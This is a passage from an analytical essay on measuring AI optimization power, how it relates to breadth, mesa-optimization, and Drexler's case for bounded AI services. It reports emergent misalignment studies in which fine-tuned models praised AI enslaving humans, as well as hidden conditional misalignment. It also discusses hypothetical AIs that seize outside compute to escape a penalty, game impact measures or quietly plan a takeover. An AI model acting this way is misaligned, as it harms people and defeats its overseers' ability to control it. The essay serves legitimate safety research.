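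One attempt to measure optimization power uses a share of utility instead of a share of probability. It calculates the fraction of the baseline's expected utility, measured upward from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 10. The best outcome accounts for 10/11 of the expected utility, so reaching it scores −log₂(10/11), or 0.14 bits. If the middle outcome had a utility of 9, reaching the best would score 0.93 bits. The score is therefore lower when the best outcome is far ahead of the others, which seems backward.

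The post rejects this version because it is too sensitive to the worst outcome. Suppose the example had a fourth outcome, worth −1,000, that could never happen. Measured from there, the real outcomes would be worth 1,000, 1,001 and 1,010, and the score for the best one would rise from 0.14 bits to 1.58, almost the same as Yudkowsky's. The post describes the effect as pushing scores arbitrarily low, whereas here the score rises, but an impossible outcome shouldn't change the score in either direction.

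Another proposal, by the researcher John Wentworth, converts utilities into a probability distribution in which an outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code based on that distribution. This gives a way to measure optimization in bits, but the number of bits by which one action beats another is exactly the difference in their expected utilities, so multiplying every utility by ten gives ten times as many bits.

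A sequel formally sets out the requirements for the score. The score should vary smoothly with its inputs and should not change when the utility scale is shifted or stretched. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score zero, and an action with higher expected utility should always score higher. A gamble between two results should receive the average of their separate scores.

They proved that a measure meets all of these requirements only if it is expected utility, measured from the baseline in some choice of unit. One example is the gain in expected utility over the baseline, divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This is a good quantity, but it adds nothing to utility theory. Because the unit could depend on the baseline in some clever way, they call their result moderately strong evidence, not proof, that no interesting measure of this kind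 exists.

Yudkowsky's score fails several of the requirements. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. One action always reaches the middle outcome, and another reaches the best or the worst with equal probability. The first action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but it scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits, while the second averages 0.79.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the requirement about gambles. He measures optimization as the smallest relative entropy between the baseline and any distribution over outcomes that is at least as good, on average, as what the action achieved. Any further change doesn't count as optimization, which addresses Gao and colleagues' objection that relative entropy includes changes irrelevant to the score. The direction of the comparison again affects the result. Under the sequel's formula, a process that is certain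 to reach the single best outcome scores infinity, but with the comparison reversed, it would score minus the logarithm of that outcome's baseline probability, the same as Yudkowsky's score.

None of these proposed fixes has replaced Yudkowsky's original score. The simplest way to compare how hard systems optimize is to use that score with a stated baseline and report separately how valuable the result is.

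### Power and effort

Optimization power describes a result and does not include the search effort used to get it, such as computing time, the number of candidates tried, or the depth of lookahead. The program that prints zero on a ten-digit printer gets 33 bits with almost no effort. Drawing 1,000 samples from the two-answer model takes a thousand times the effort of drawing one but yields only 1 bit.

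Efficient methods need fewer steps to reach the same result. To find one name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program can look at the middle entry, discard half of the list, and repeat. It needs about 20 looks, one for each bit, while picking at random would take about a million attempts. Yudkowsky made a similar point when a commenter suggested that finding the highest of many hills should count for more than climbing a single hill. He replied that one method gets stuck where another succeeds immediately, so he preferred a measure that doesn't depend on the search method. Measuring by difficulty would also have odd results. Programmers had recently written a program that plays checkers perfectly from the starting position, so by that standard playing checkers would no longer require any optimization power.

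The same trade-off appears in language models. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. Its best-of-64 version beat the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites. Best-of-n sampling needs extra computation for every answer, while reinforcement learning needs most of its computation once, during training. At small amounts of optimization, best-of-n sampling gets more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning does, which is why OpenAI says that "not all nats are equal". At large amounts it becomes impractical, since reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per answer.

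### Selection pressure and run-time search

Measuring the final result doesn't separate the effects of selection pressure from those of run-time search. A bottle cap is the extreme case because designers have optimized it to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself does no search.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, uses this example in *Selection vs Control* (2019), where he divides optimization into two kinds. He defines selection as any process that can try many options and score each one, and control as a process that acts on the world and gets only one path through it, such as a heat-seeking missile. This division differs from the one between training a system and running it. Selection includes training, which tests a long series of settings for a network, but it also includes a chess engine's search through possible moves, which happens while the engine runs.

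Measuring the optimization power of a selection process is fairly objective, because the options and the scoring rule are explicit and anyone can compare the output with a random option. A missile, by contrast, flies only once, and to score it someone has to decide what else it might have done and what it was aiming at.

Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller because every move counts, and it chooses each move by selection. Demski points out that such a system can be scored as a selector, by how highly the options it finds rate in its own world model, or as a controller, by how well it achieves its goal in the actual environment. The world model limits how much search can help. Searching twice as deep can bring Stockfish closer to the best move by its own estimate, but it won't help Stockfish find an opponent's psychological weakness.

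Conversely, search processes often design controllers. Engineers train robot controllers in simulated physics, where they can easily test many versions, and evolution produced plants similarly. The resulting controller can be very good at its job while doing little or no searching itself. Demski thinks such a system could still be badly misaligned, meaning that it pursues something people don't want, but that it wouldn't explicitly plan to betray anyone. He adds that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident about that, and that he remains somewhat confused about the distinction. It may be more a distinction between ways of analyzing a system than between kinds of system.

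Evaluators can separate selection pressure from run-time search by changing the baseline. If they compare a trained model's best-of-1,000 answer with random text, the score includes everything that training contributed. To measure only the run-time search, they can compare that answer with the same model's single answers. Measured by relative entropy, best-of-1,000 then scores at most about 8.5 bits, while sampling only from the top 1/1,000 of the model's answers would score about 10. A developer who tests 1,000 finished models and releases the best one also applies about 10 bits, as selection pressure on whole models.

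Yudkowsky noticed a similar question about how to count the optimization in Deep Blue. Its programmers did their optimization once, but the machine had to search again in every game.

These contributions don't always add up. They do when someone draws 1,000 batches of 1,000 samples, keeps the best of each batch and then picks the best of those. The result is the same as the best of 1,000,000 samples, so two selections of about ten bits each give about twenty bits. But if training has made a model give nearly the same answer every time, further sampling gains almost nothing, as in the two-answer example.

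### What computing power can stand in for

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these quantities to measure. A developer can count operations without choosing a baseline, ranking outcomes or knowing what a system will do. When the model, the scoring rule and the method are fixed, compute is also a reasonable guide to optimization power. In best-of-n sampling, for example, doubling the compute adds about one bit of optimization power, at least until the samples start to repeat.

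The link between compute and optimization power is much weaker across methods. Finding one name in a sorted list of about a million is 20 bits of optimization, whether by repeatedly halving the list or by picking names at random, but picking at random takes about 50,000 times as many steps. A better algorithm can therefore raise optimization power while compute stays the same or falls. A count of operations also doesn't show whether the extra bits gained anything valuable.

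Training compute, which some laws use as a threshold for regulating models, has a further problem as a measure of optimization power because developers also use it to increase breadth. One developer might use a given amount to teach a network chemistry, history and forty languages, while another might use the same amount to improve a program's play at a single game. The total doesn't show how each developer divided compute between breadth and optimization power.

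Training compute also leaves out any optimization applied after training. An operator who draws 60,000 samples for every answer uses the same trained model, and so the same training compute, as one who draws a single sample. The first operator's answers can still be up to 10 nats further from the baseline.

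## How far breadth and optimization power vary independently

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which combines optimization power, breadth and efficient use of resources, so it makes sense to ask whether a system can have a lot of one and little of another.

Yudkowsky illustrated breadth with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither can do the other's work, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Breadth also matters in a conflict. Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, but Kasparov could have stopped it by kicking the computer off the table. The kick would have taken very little optimization, but it was in a domain that Deep Blue's world model didn't cover.

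The third factor, resources, is the hardest to measure. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that it would make more sense to use a production function, which describes how output on a particular task changes with each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving". Suppose one system gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second system reaches outcomes about a trillion times rarer with only twice the work, so it is probably much better designed. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for ranking systems by what they achieve with equal resources, which would leave some pairs unranked.

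Other writers merge breadth and power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) uses "optimization power" to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Stockfish, which only plays chess, has very little optimization power in that sense. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes a common picture in which AI advances along a single line from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. That picture leaves out systems that are both narrow and very strong, because a program that excels at one task still counts as subhuman.

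### A system in every corner

A grid with two dimensions has room for such systems. Here "strong" means better than people who are skilled at the task.

| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow competence** | a tic-tac-toe program | Stockfish |
| **Broad competence** | an early chat model giving one answer | natural selection; AlphaEvolve |

A tic-tac-toe program can play perfectly from a few simple rules, but so can most adults who know the game. The game leaves little to optimize. If the board fills, the first player chooses among nine squares, then seven, five and three, and then takes the last one. That gives 945 sequences of choices, so picking a single one takes less than 10 bits of optimization power, even measured against random play. In a 40-move chess game with about 32 legal moves at each turn, always finding the single best move would take 200 bits.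 Chess is also one narrow task, but it gives Stockfish's search far more to optimize.

Early versions of ChatGPT count as broad but weak because Morris and colleagues rated them roughly level with an unskilled person across most tasks. But even a mediocre essay would score very high on optimization power if the baseline were random letters.

Natural selection is the oldest example in the last corner. It produced both the bee and the beaver, and human engineers are only beginning to match some of its designs, but it is very inefficient. Yudkowsky thought that engineers given the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce overwhelmingly better products. Among AI systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve fits here because it uses broadly trained language models to propose programs and then applies strong selection to them, though for one narrow objective at a time.

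Every combination is therefore possible, but some may be much easier to build than others.

### More compute for a single game

One way to test whether optimization power can rise while breadth stays the same is to give a system increasing amounts of compute for a single task. Jones (2021) did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He chose Hex partly because its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size.

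Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns entirely by playing against itself. During training, a tree search looks ahead through possible moves and improves on the network's own choices, and the network learns from the resulting games. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other for 1,024 matches per pair, and rated them on a scale where perfect play is zero.

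Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a simple contest that uses best-of-n sampling, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. Jones says this could be a coincidence and wants to see whether it appears in other games.

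The compute needed for perfect play in Hex grew sevenfold with each step in board size, or about 118,000-fold over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9, although the rules and the objective stayed the same. Calling a system "a Hex player" therefore tells us very little about how much optimization went into it.

Jones had used a search of 64 positions, or nodes, per move throughout. He then froze networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes. The same network played substantially better with larger searches. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fits curves to the results for one of these networks, points out that the search during training never changed, so the differences in strength come entirely from run-time search.

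Training and search could also substitute for each other. For every tenfold increase in training compute, Jones could cut search by a factor of about 15 without losing strength, down to a minimum of one node. A program that searches 225 nodes per move should therefore play about as well as one that searches a single node but was trained with 100 times the compute. This is close to the function Hanson had asked for, which relates performance on one task to two inputs.

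Throughout these experiments, the programs could do nothing except play Hex. Their objective, knowledge, competence and reach stayed narrow while their play went from random to perfect. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago. All of these are small games with exact rules and a clear winner, so the smooth scaling may not carry over to tasks like giving legal advice. Even without smooth scaling, optimization power can increase while breadth stays fixed, because an operator can let almost any model take more samples or reason for longer without teaching it a new subject.

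### Diverse situations favor learned search

Jones had expected run-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute, so the exchange rate surprised him. He explained it by noting that search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to prepare for every position that might come up. This difference is also a reason to expect breadth and run-time search to often occur together.

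*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple model of when training will produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Nobody has to program the search into it, because training can arrive at search by favoring networks that do well.

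In the model, a system faces N different situations, each of which needs a completely different way of acting. Training supplies P bits of optimization in total. Some of it can go into teaching the network to search, and a network that can do x bits of search costs f(x) bits of training. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's behavior directly, and they have to be shared among all N situations. Search doesn't have to be shared, because the network can apply all of it to whichever situation it is in. The optimization that reaches each situation is therefore

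(P − f(x))/N + x,

and training picks the x that makes this as large as possible.

Using N bits of training for direct tuning gives every situation one extra bit. Teaching the network one more bit of search has the same effect, so search is the better use of training as long as teaching it takes fewer than N bits. This limit rises with N.

The paper leaves f(x) unspecified, but the effect is easy to see with made-up numbers. Suppose P is 10,000 bits and f(x) = x².

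| Different situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per situation, in bits | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost no optimization power when a system handles one situation, but supplies all of it when the system handles a thousand. The total optimization power in each situation also falls as the number of situations (N) rises, so a developer with a fixed training budget has to give up some of it to gain breadth.

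Hubinger and colleagues offer plants and animals as an analogy. Evolution has to spread its optimization over a huge variety of circumstances, so the responses it builds directly into plants are simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do on the spot, and humans can do so even in circumstances their ancestors never encountered.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is that no situation has anything in common with another. Google's translator for 12 language pairs was no larger than a single-pair one, so tuning for one pair must have helped with the others. Where tasks overlap that much, the effective N is much smaller than the number of tasks, and the pressure toward search is weaker. The model also adds bits of optimization from training to bits from search, though the two are not always additive.

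N also differs from task breadth. Chess is a single task, but almost every middle-game position is new, so N is enormous. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the best programs for chess, Go and shogi use a search that programmers wrote by hand, because training alone doesn't scale to so many positions. They suspect that a plain network could play chess well only if it learned something like a tree search. If training favors simple solutions, it can favor search even when there is only one situation. A general method for solving mazes is shorter to write down than the directions through one long, complicated maze, so training might produce the general method from a single maze.

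*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that training each system on a restricted set of tasks, perhaps by building many separate AI services, might make mesa-optimizers less likely. This should work for a service that sorts parcels by postcode, but it gives much less assurance for a route planner, which has an equally narrow job but may face a new problem with every request.

Broad knowledge may also encourage search because people often pursue goals by comparing options. A system that predicts people well may have to represent that process, and it could then reuse the same machinery for its own optimization. By this argument, even a translation system with a narrow objective has some tendency toward search, because it needs to understand human motives.

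All of this was theory in 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave no examples from existing systems, most of which they thought were too simple. They also noted that "optimizer" has no precise general definition and that researchers have trouble seeing what a network does internally. Reasoning models, which came later, look like the predicted move toward run-time search, but it is harder to establish whether they represent an objective internally, as the 2019 definition requires.

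### Broad training makes narrow search cheaper

Search takes fewer attempts when the options it examines are already good. Suppose someone needs a program 100 characters long, written with an alphabet of 64 symbols. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible strings. If about a million of them (2²⁰) work, random typing needs around 2⁵⁸⁰ attempts, more than any computer could make. A language model that writes a working program once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand. Either way, finding a working program takes 580 bits of optimization relative to picking a string at random, but with the model, training supplies about 570 of them and run-time search only about ten.

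Two experiments in this section suggest how large the saving can be, although they differ too much for an exact comparison. Jones's networks began with no knowledge of Hex, and he allowed up to two billion samples of play to train each one on the 9×9 board. Researchers at Truthful AI and other groups needed only 6,000 examples to change how GPT-4o writes code, because it could already program.

Relevant knowledge can reduce the amount of search needed even if the model is not broad. A model trained only on code might propose programs just as well as one that also knows French history. But developers can spread the cost of training one broad model over thousands of uses, and few narrow tasks would justify that much training by themselves. A company that wants strong search on a narrow problem therefore has a good reason to start from a broad model. The resulting service has a narrow objective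 but many capabilities that its task doesn't require.

### Narrow training can change behavior broadly

The more a model can do outside the task it is being trained on, the more narrow training can disturb. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, without any comment. On new requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did.

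The researchers then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. The researchers first released the result in February 2025 and called the effect emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers is near zero in weaker models and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, so greater general ability seems to make the effect worse.

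Their controls help to show what causes the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for example to teach a security class, and this produced no similar misalignment either. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. A developer who checks only whether the training task is narrow would see no difference between the harmful dataset and the harmless one.

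The training data can be narrower still. In another experiment, a model instructed to be evil wrote continuations of number sequences. The researchers removed the instructions and fine-tuned new models on the sequences alone, which included numbers such as 666 and 911. These models also gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question's format was similar to the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a similar experiment that filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations. Sequences from a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code could still pass on the misalignment.

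Other groups have found the effect in other settings. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews work in which fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on that developers use for fine-tuning, was enough. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

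The explanation is still in dispute. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the alignment that developers had already trained into a model. Erosion alone would not explain misalignment in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no alignment training. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in a base version of Qwen too, at a higher rate than in the version with alignment training. That counts against erosion as a complete explanation, but the comparison is shaky. The base model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to put each question inside a programming task, where it can be hard to tell whether an answer is misaligned or just insecure code.

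Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning changed models' internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. Fine-tuning harmed the answers to some questions more than others, and the activity a question produced before fine-tuning could partly predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. Both findings are consistent with a model that uses the same internal mechanisms for many tasks, so that optimizing it for one task also changes how it performs others.

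More training on the narrow task makes the misalignment worse. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen models every ten steps. From about step 40, the models trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code, and their probability of making misaligned choices kept rising. Performance on the coding task had begun to diverge earlier and kept improving, so stopping training early is not a simple way to keep the skill without the misalignment.

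Mixing good examples into the training data can hide misalignment caused by narrow training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a blend of insecure code and ordinary helpful data looked aligned in standard tests. They gave misaligned answers when the prompt put them in a coding context, and did so more often as the share of insecure code in the training data rose. The pattern held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Testing such a model only on general questions would miss that the training had affected more than how it writes code.

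None of this shows that narrow training makes a model pursue harmful ends. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as diffuse and without a goal, so the experiments concern the effects of selection pressure and provide little evidence about run-time search. The effect can spread because the network is broad. If Jones had trained a Hex program on terrible moves, it would only have played Hex terribly, because it had no other behavior to corrupt.

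### Which kinds of breadth are independent of optimization

The breadth of a system's objective is independent of both selection pressure and run-time search. Developers can optimize for a single score gently or extremely hard, so no one can infer a service's optimization power from the narrowness of its job.

Reach is also independent of how hard a system optimizes, as long as an operator sets that reach through permissions. This independence is less secure when the system can search for ways around the permissions, which requires knowledge of the computers or people that enforce them. Stockfish could search a thousand times longer without finding one, because it searches only over chess moves.

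A developer can greatly increase selection pressure or run-time search while a system's knowledge and competence stay narrow, but widening them affects optimization. Relevant knowledge reduces the search needed for a given result, so a cap of 1,000 attempts per request is a tight limit on a program that guesses at random but can be a loose one for a model that already knows most of what the task requires. Training on more varied situations favors systems that search. Selection pressure on a broad model can also change its behavior in areas far from the target task.

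## Whether the case for AI services assumes weak optimization

Drexler devotes a section of his report to arguing that developers can optimize an AI service very hard, even at a superintelligent level, and that under the right conditions this makes the service safer. Each service can still seem modest, with a small job, a budget and a deadline, which can sound reassuring. Ngo's summary of Drexler's model in *Comments on CAIS* encourages that impression by listing among the model's claims that no entity will be "optimising extremely hard towards its goals" in the way that most AI safety researchers worry about.

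### Strong optimization as a constraint

Drexler starts with an analogy to physical engineering. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record. Engineers who optimize a car for speed leave out whatever adds weight without adding speed, including passenger seats. He expects that an efficient translation system will likewise never plan a vehicle's path, and an efficient path planner will never translate, because off-task capabilities use resources and developers who take this into account will leave them out.

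After twenty bits of optimization, only about one in a million possible designs remains. The remaining designs resemble each other in whatever the score rewards or penalizes, but they can still differ in anything it ignores. If a developer's score ignores size and running cost, optimization does not select against off-task capabilities.

Drexler then applies the idea to planning, which takes computation and information. If developers have cut both to what the task needs, he argues, even a powerful system with a badly defined goal has little with which to form the perverse plans people often fear, which work through unexpected mechanisms and have surprising side effects. He adds that this can prevent risks nobody has considered, since developers don't have to list the dangerous plans in advance. He makes the same argument about AI systems that help to build other AI systems, whose optimized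 components would have no spare capacity to plan world domination, however complicated their insides.

The argument makes four assumptions:

- The objective has limits in space, time and scope. Effects that are far away, long after the job or outside its subject add nothing to the score, so the system gains nothing by aiming at them.
- Using resources lowers the score.
- Off-task effects that matter to people lower the score.
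- Development gets close enough to the best possible design to remove off-task capabilities.

Drexler states the limits and the two costs explicitly and calls them natural conditions for AI services. He mostly takes for granted that systems come close to the optimum, though he writes that even approximate optimization strongly constrains a system. He doesn't claim that strong optimization is safe without the limits and costs, and he warns that bad actors could direct strongly optimized systems at open-ended goals, such as exploiting internet access to get as rich as possible. He also writes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe AGI agents, which fits the fact that real objectives can be more or less limited and real costs more or less complete.

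### Search during development and search on the job

Most of the optimization in this argument is selection pressure from developers and competing products, which acts on a system before anyone uses it. Drexler mentions pressure on model size, training time and the cost of running the model. He also argues that optimizing a service is itself a bounded task. It means designing a system for a given job, on given machines, within an acceptably short time, which does not require open-ended action in the world. He extends the point to systems that design systems that design systems.

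Drexler assumes strong optimization during development. He concludes, rather than assumes, that we should expect the finished service to do little off-task search, and he sets no limit on search that serves the task. In a later email, which Shah published with his permission, Drexler wrote that flexible computation in pursuit of a bounded task seems "simply useful", whatever the planning horizon or the range of knowledge it requires. A delivery service that compares a trillion routes could still be the kind of system he has in mind.

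Shah's summary describes how training would limit off-task search. If a system spends some of its time considering weird plans, such as breaking out of the computer that confines it, it will typically find none that help, and training will replace the habit with more useful thinking. This argument is convincing as long as the weird plans fail, because training only removes habits that don't raise the score. If a system became capable enough for a weird plan to work, and the score didn't count the harm, training would reinforce the habit instead.

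Shah also doubted that the report had dealt with systems that learn or plan while they work, for example by using an external memory. Two years later he felt this more strongly. He wrote that an AI wouldn't learn to take over the world by trial and error, so its developers might never see an early attempt. Instead, it would make a plan, study whatever the plan required and act once it was confident. If the plan involved a pandemic, it could learn genetics from textbooks. He linked this to mesa-optimization, in which training produces a network that does its own search. Drexler's race car analogy doesn't cover that possibility, since a car's designers do all the searching.

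### A cauldron that is never certainly full

Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI safety, has an example that bears on whether a limited objective limits effort. Its page *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by optimizing a limited part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips. The subtler case comes from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick keeps pouring water until the workshop floods.

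Suppose Mickey gives the broomstick a much more careful order. The cauldron must be at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and the outcome is worth 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. This objective concerns one cauldron and ends at a fixed time, and a few buckets seem enough to earn the maximum score.

A broomstick that maximizes its expected score will still flood the workshop. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera may be faulty or its memory corrupted. The score is either 1 or 0, so the expected score equals the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose this probability is 99% after a few buckets, and that more water and a second camera would raise it to 99.99%. The expected score would rise by only 0.0099, but the objective has no penalty for the extra effort. The next improvement will be smaller and also carry no penalty, so the broomstick keeps increasing its effort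 until it reaches its limit.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the same point about a machine asked to paint one car pink. Its score can't rise above 1 either, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected score.

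The deadline restricts what can raise the score, since pouring water after 1 p.m. adds nothing to it. But it gives the broomstick no reason to avoid harm that comes later. Arbital notes that nothing in the order stops the broomstick from destroying the world after 1 p.m.

Limits in space, time and scope are therefore not enough by themselves. Drexler doesn't claim they are, since he also wants the score to penalize resource use.

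### What a price on effort does

Suppose the broomstick works in rounds, each consisting of some pouring and a fresh check of the water level, and each round cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was. The first round adds 0.9 to the expected score, the second adds 0.09, the third 0.009 and the fourth 0.0009. The third and fourth rounds together raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.99%. If every round also carries a fixed penalty, the broomstick stops as soon as the next round would add less to the expected score than the penalty takes away.

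| Price per round | Rounds worth doing | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 0.000001 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 0 | no limit | ever smaller |

Making the penalty 1,000 times smaller, from 0.001 to 0.000001, adds only three rounds, so developers don't need to choose it precisely, which helps Drexler's case. Any penalty above zero turns an endless task into a short one, at least when each round gains so much less than the one before.

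That condition fails for many open-ended goals. A system that earns money for its owner may gain about as much from its thousandth investment as from its first. If each investment brings in $10 and costs $1 in computing, the system has no reason to stop investing until it runs out of money or machines. A price on effort and a limit on the objective work well together, but each has little effect alone.

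The cauldron example also assumes that the broomstick knows enough about the world to doubt its own camera, and that it searches at run time for anything that might raise the probability that the cauldron is full. A float valve in a toilet tank does nearly the same job by shutting off the water at a set level. Engineers could apply strong selection pressure by testing a million valve designs and keeping the best one, but that valve would still do no searching. If it had a 1% chance of sticking, nothing inside it would work to reduce that chance. For services like the valve, Drexler is right that harder optimization in development brings them no closer to flooding the house.

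A service that makes plans is more like the broomstick, so the service itself has to weigh the penalty for using computation when it plans. Developers may penalize computation throughout training, but if the trained network searches for plans using its own objective, that objective may not include the penalty.

Saving resources can also become an open-ended goal. Arbital points out that even if the main goal is a proper task, some subprocess might try to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". Drexler wants developers to cut wasted resources, and when they do so during a project with its own budget and deadline, the cutting ends with the project. A running system that had to keep reducing its own memory use, with no penalty for the effort, would have the same problem as the broomstick.

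Another way to stop the broomstick is to have it accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, a rule called satisficing. A few buckets then suffice, and more strenuous plans no longer count as better. Arbital tentatively counts this as a real task. But the broomstick could still flood the workshop, because that plan also scores above 0.95. Arbital points out that a broomstick able to modify itself could also replace itself with a maximizer, since that would probably score above 0.95 too. Penalizing effort works better against flooding, which wastes water and time, but it helps less against self-replacement if building a maximizer takes little effort.

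### Whether a service would seize resources

Shah had said that a service could be approximately rational in the decision theorist's sense, as long as its utility function was bounded. Ngo asked whether such a service would seize extra resources for its bounded job. He argued that a service that declined them wouldn't be rational with respect to its utility function, while one that took them seemed rather unsafe, and he couldn't see how taking them fitted Drexler's requirement of bounded resources.

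Shah accepted that it would take them and hoped that a time limit would make this harmless. Drexler's resource cost is another answer, though neither of them used it in this exchange. If the score subtracts the cost of everything the service uses, a perfectly rational service can decline to seize a data center because doing so would subtract more from the score than it added.

Whether a penalty on computing discourages a service from seeking more resources depends on which computing the developer measures. Suppose a service is penalized 0.001 for every hour of computing on its own machine, but computing elsewhere isn't measured. If the service can get access to another computer, it gains 0.001 for each hour of work it moves there. In this respect a partial penalty is worse than none, because it gives the service a reason to seek outside computing that it wouldn't otherwise have had. To avoid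 this, the developer has to penalize the use of resources wherever they come from, or make sure that the service can't reach outside ones.

For many services, cutting off access to a resource is easier than pricing it accurately. A translation program that receives text and returns text doesn't need an accurate price on data centers, because it can't rent one. Such a service is safe mostly because its reach is narrow, and it would remain safe even with a fairly bad objective.

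### Charging for side effects

Drexler argues that with a bounded objective, remote and long-term effects contribute nothing to the score, so the system won't actively pursue them. Because it could still cause such effects without pursuing them, he also proposes penalizing unintended effects that matter to people. Stronger optimization will then tend to reduce those effects. He cites work by Armstrong and Levinstein on AI with a reduced impact on the world.

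Arbital reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same kind of penalty. It argues that a low-impact system told to paint one car pink would try as hard as it could to reduce its measured impact to zero. Searching through strange extremes for reductions in the twentieth decimal place would tend to break an impact measure with even a subtle flaw. Arbital would rather combine the measure with mild optimization, so that the system gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to lower it.

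Both can be right, depending on how good the measure is. A delivery company might penalize its routing service for every noise complaint. A weak optimizer might avoid the streets around a hospital, while a strong one could send trucks through neighborhoods that rarely complain, perhaps because the residents work nights or don't know whom to call. Complaints would fall, but the noise would stay the same. Harder optimization reduces what the developer measures, so Drexler's claim holds only as far as the measure covers what people care about.

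His proposed safeguard is a model that predicts human approval. Developers would train it on large collections of human opinions and on challenges that members of the public write to test it. Ideally, he writes, it would have general knowledge of the world and could reason about cause and effect and the range of possible human reactions. Narrow services would thus be safeguarded by a system with very broad knowledge, though its objective, predicting what people approve of, would still be narrow.

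In his discussion of the report, Shah compared this with an agent that tried to predict approval as accurately as possible by any means. Such an agent might manipulate people to make their approval easier to predict. Shah argued that this wouldn't happen with services because the approval model doesn't search over possibilities that involve manipulating anyone. This defense does depend on limiting which options the run-time search covers, but within those options the search can be as strong as the developer likes.

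Current training doesn't always penalize off-task effects. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the training objective measured only how well the model reproduced the code, and the model's answers to other questions got worse. A penalty for off-task effects might have prevented this, but someone would have had to think of testing subjects with no obvious connection to the task.

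### Ngo's trade-off between power and safety

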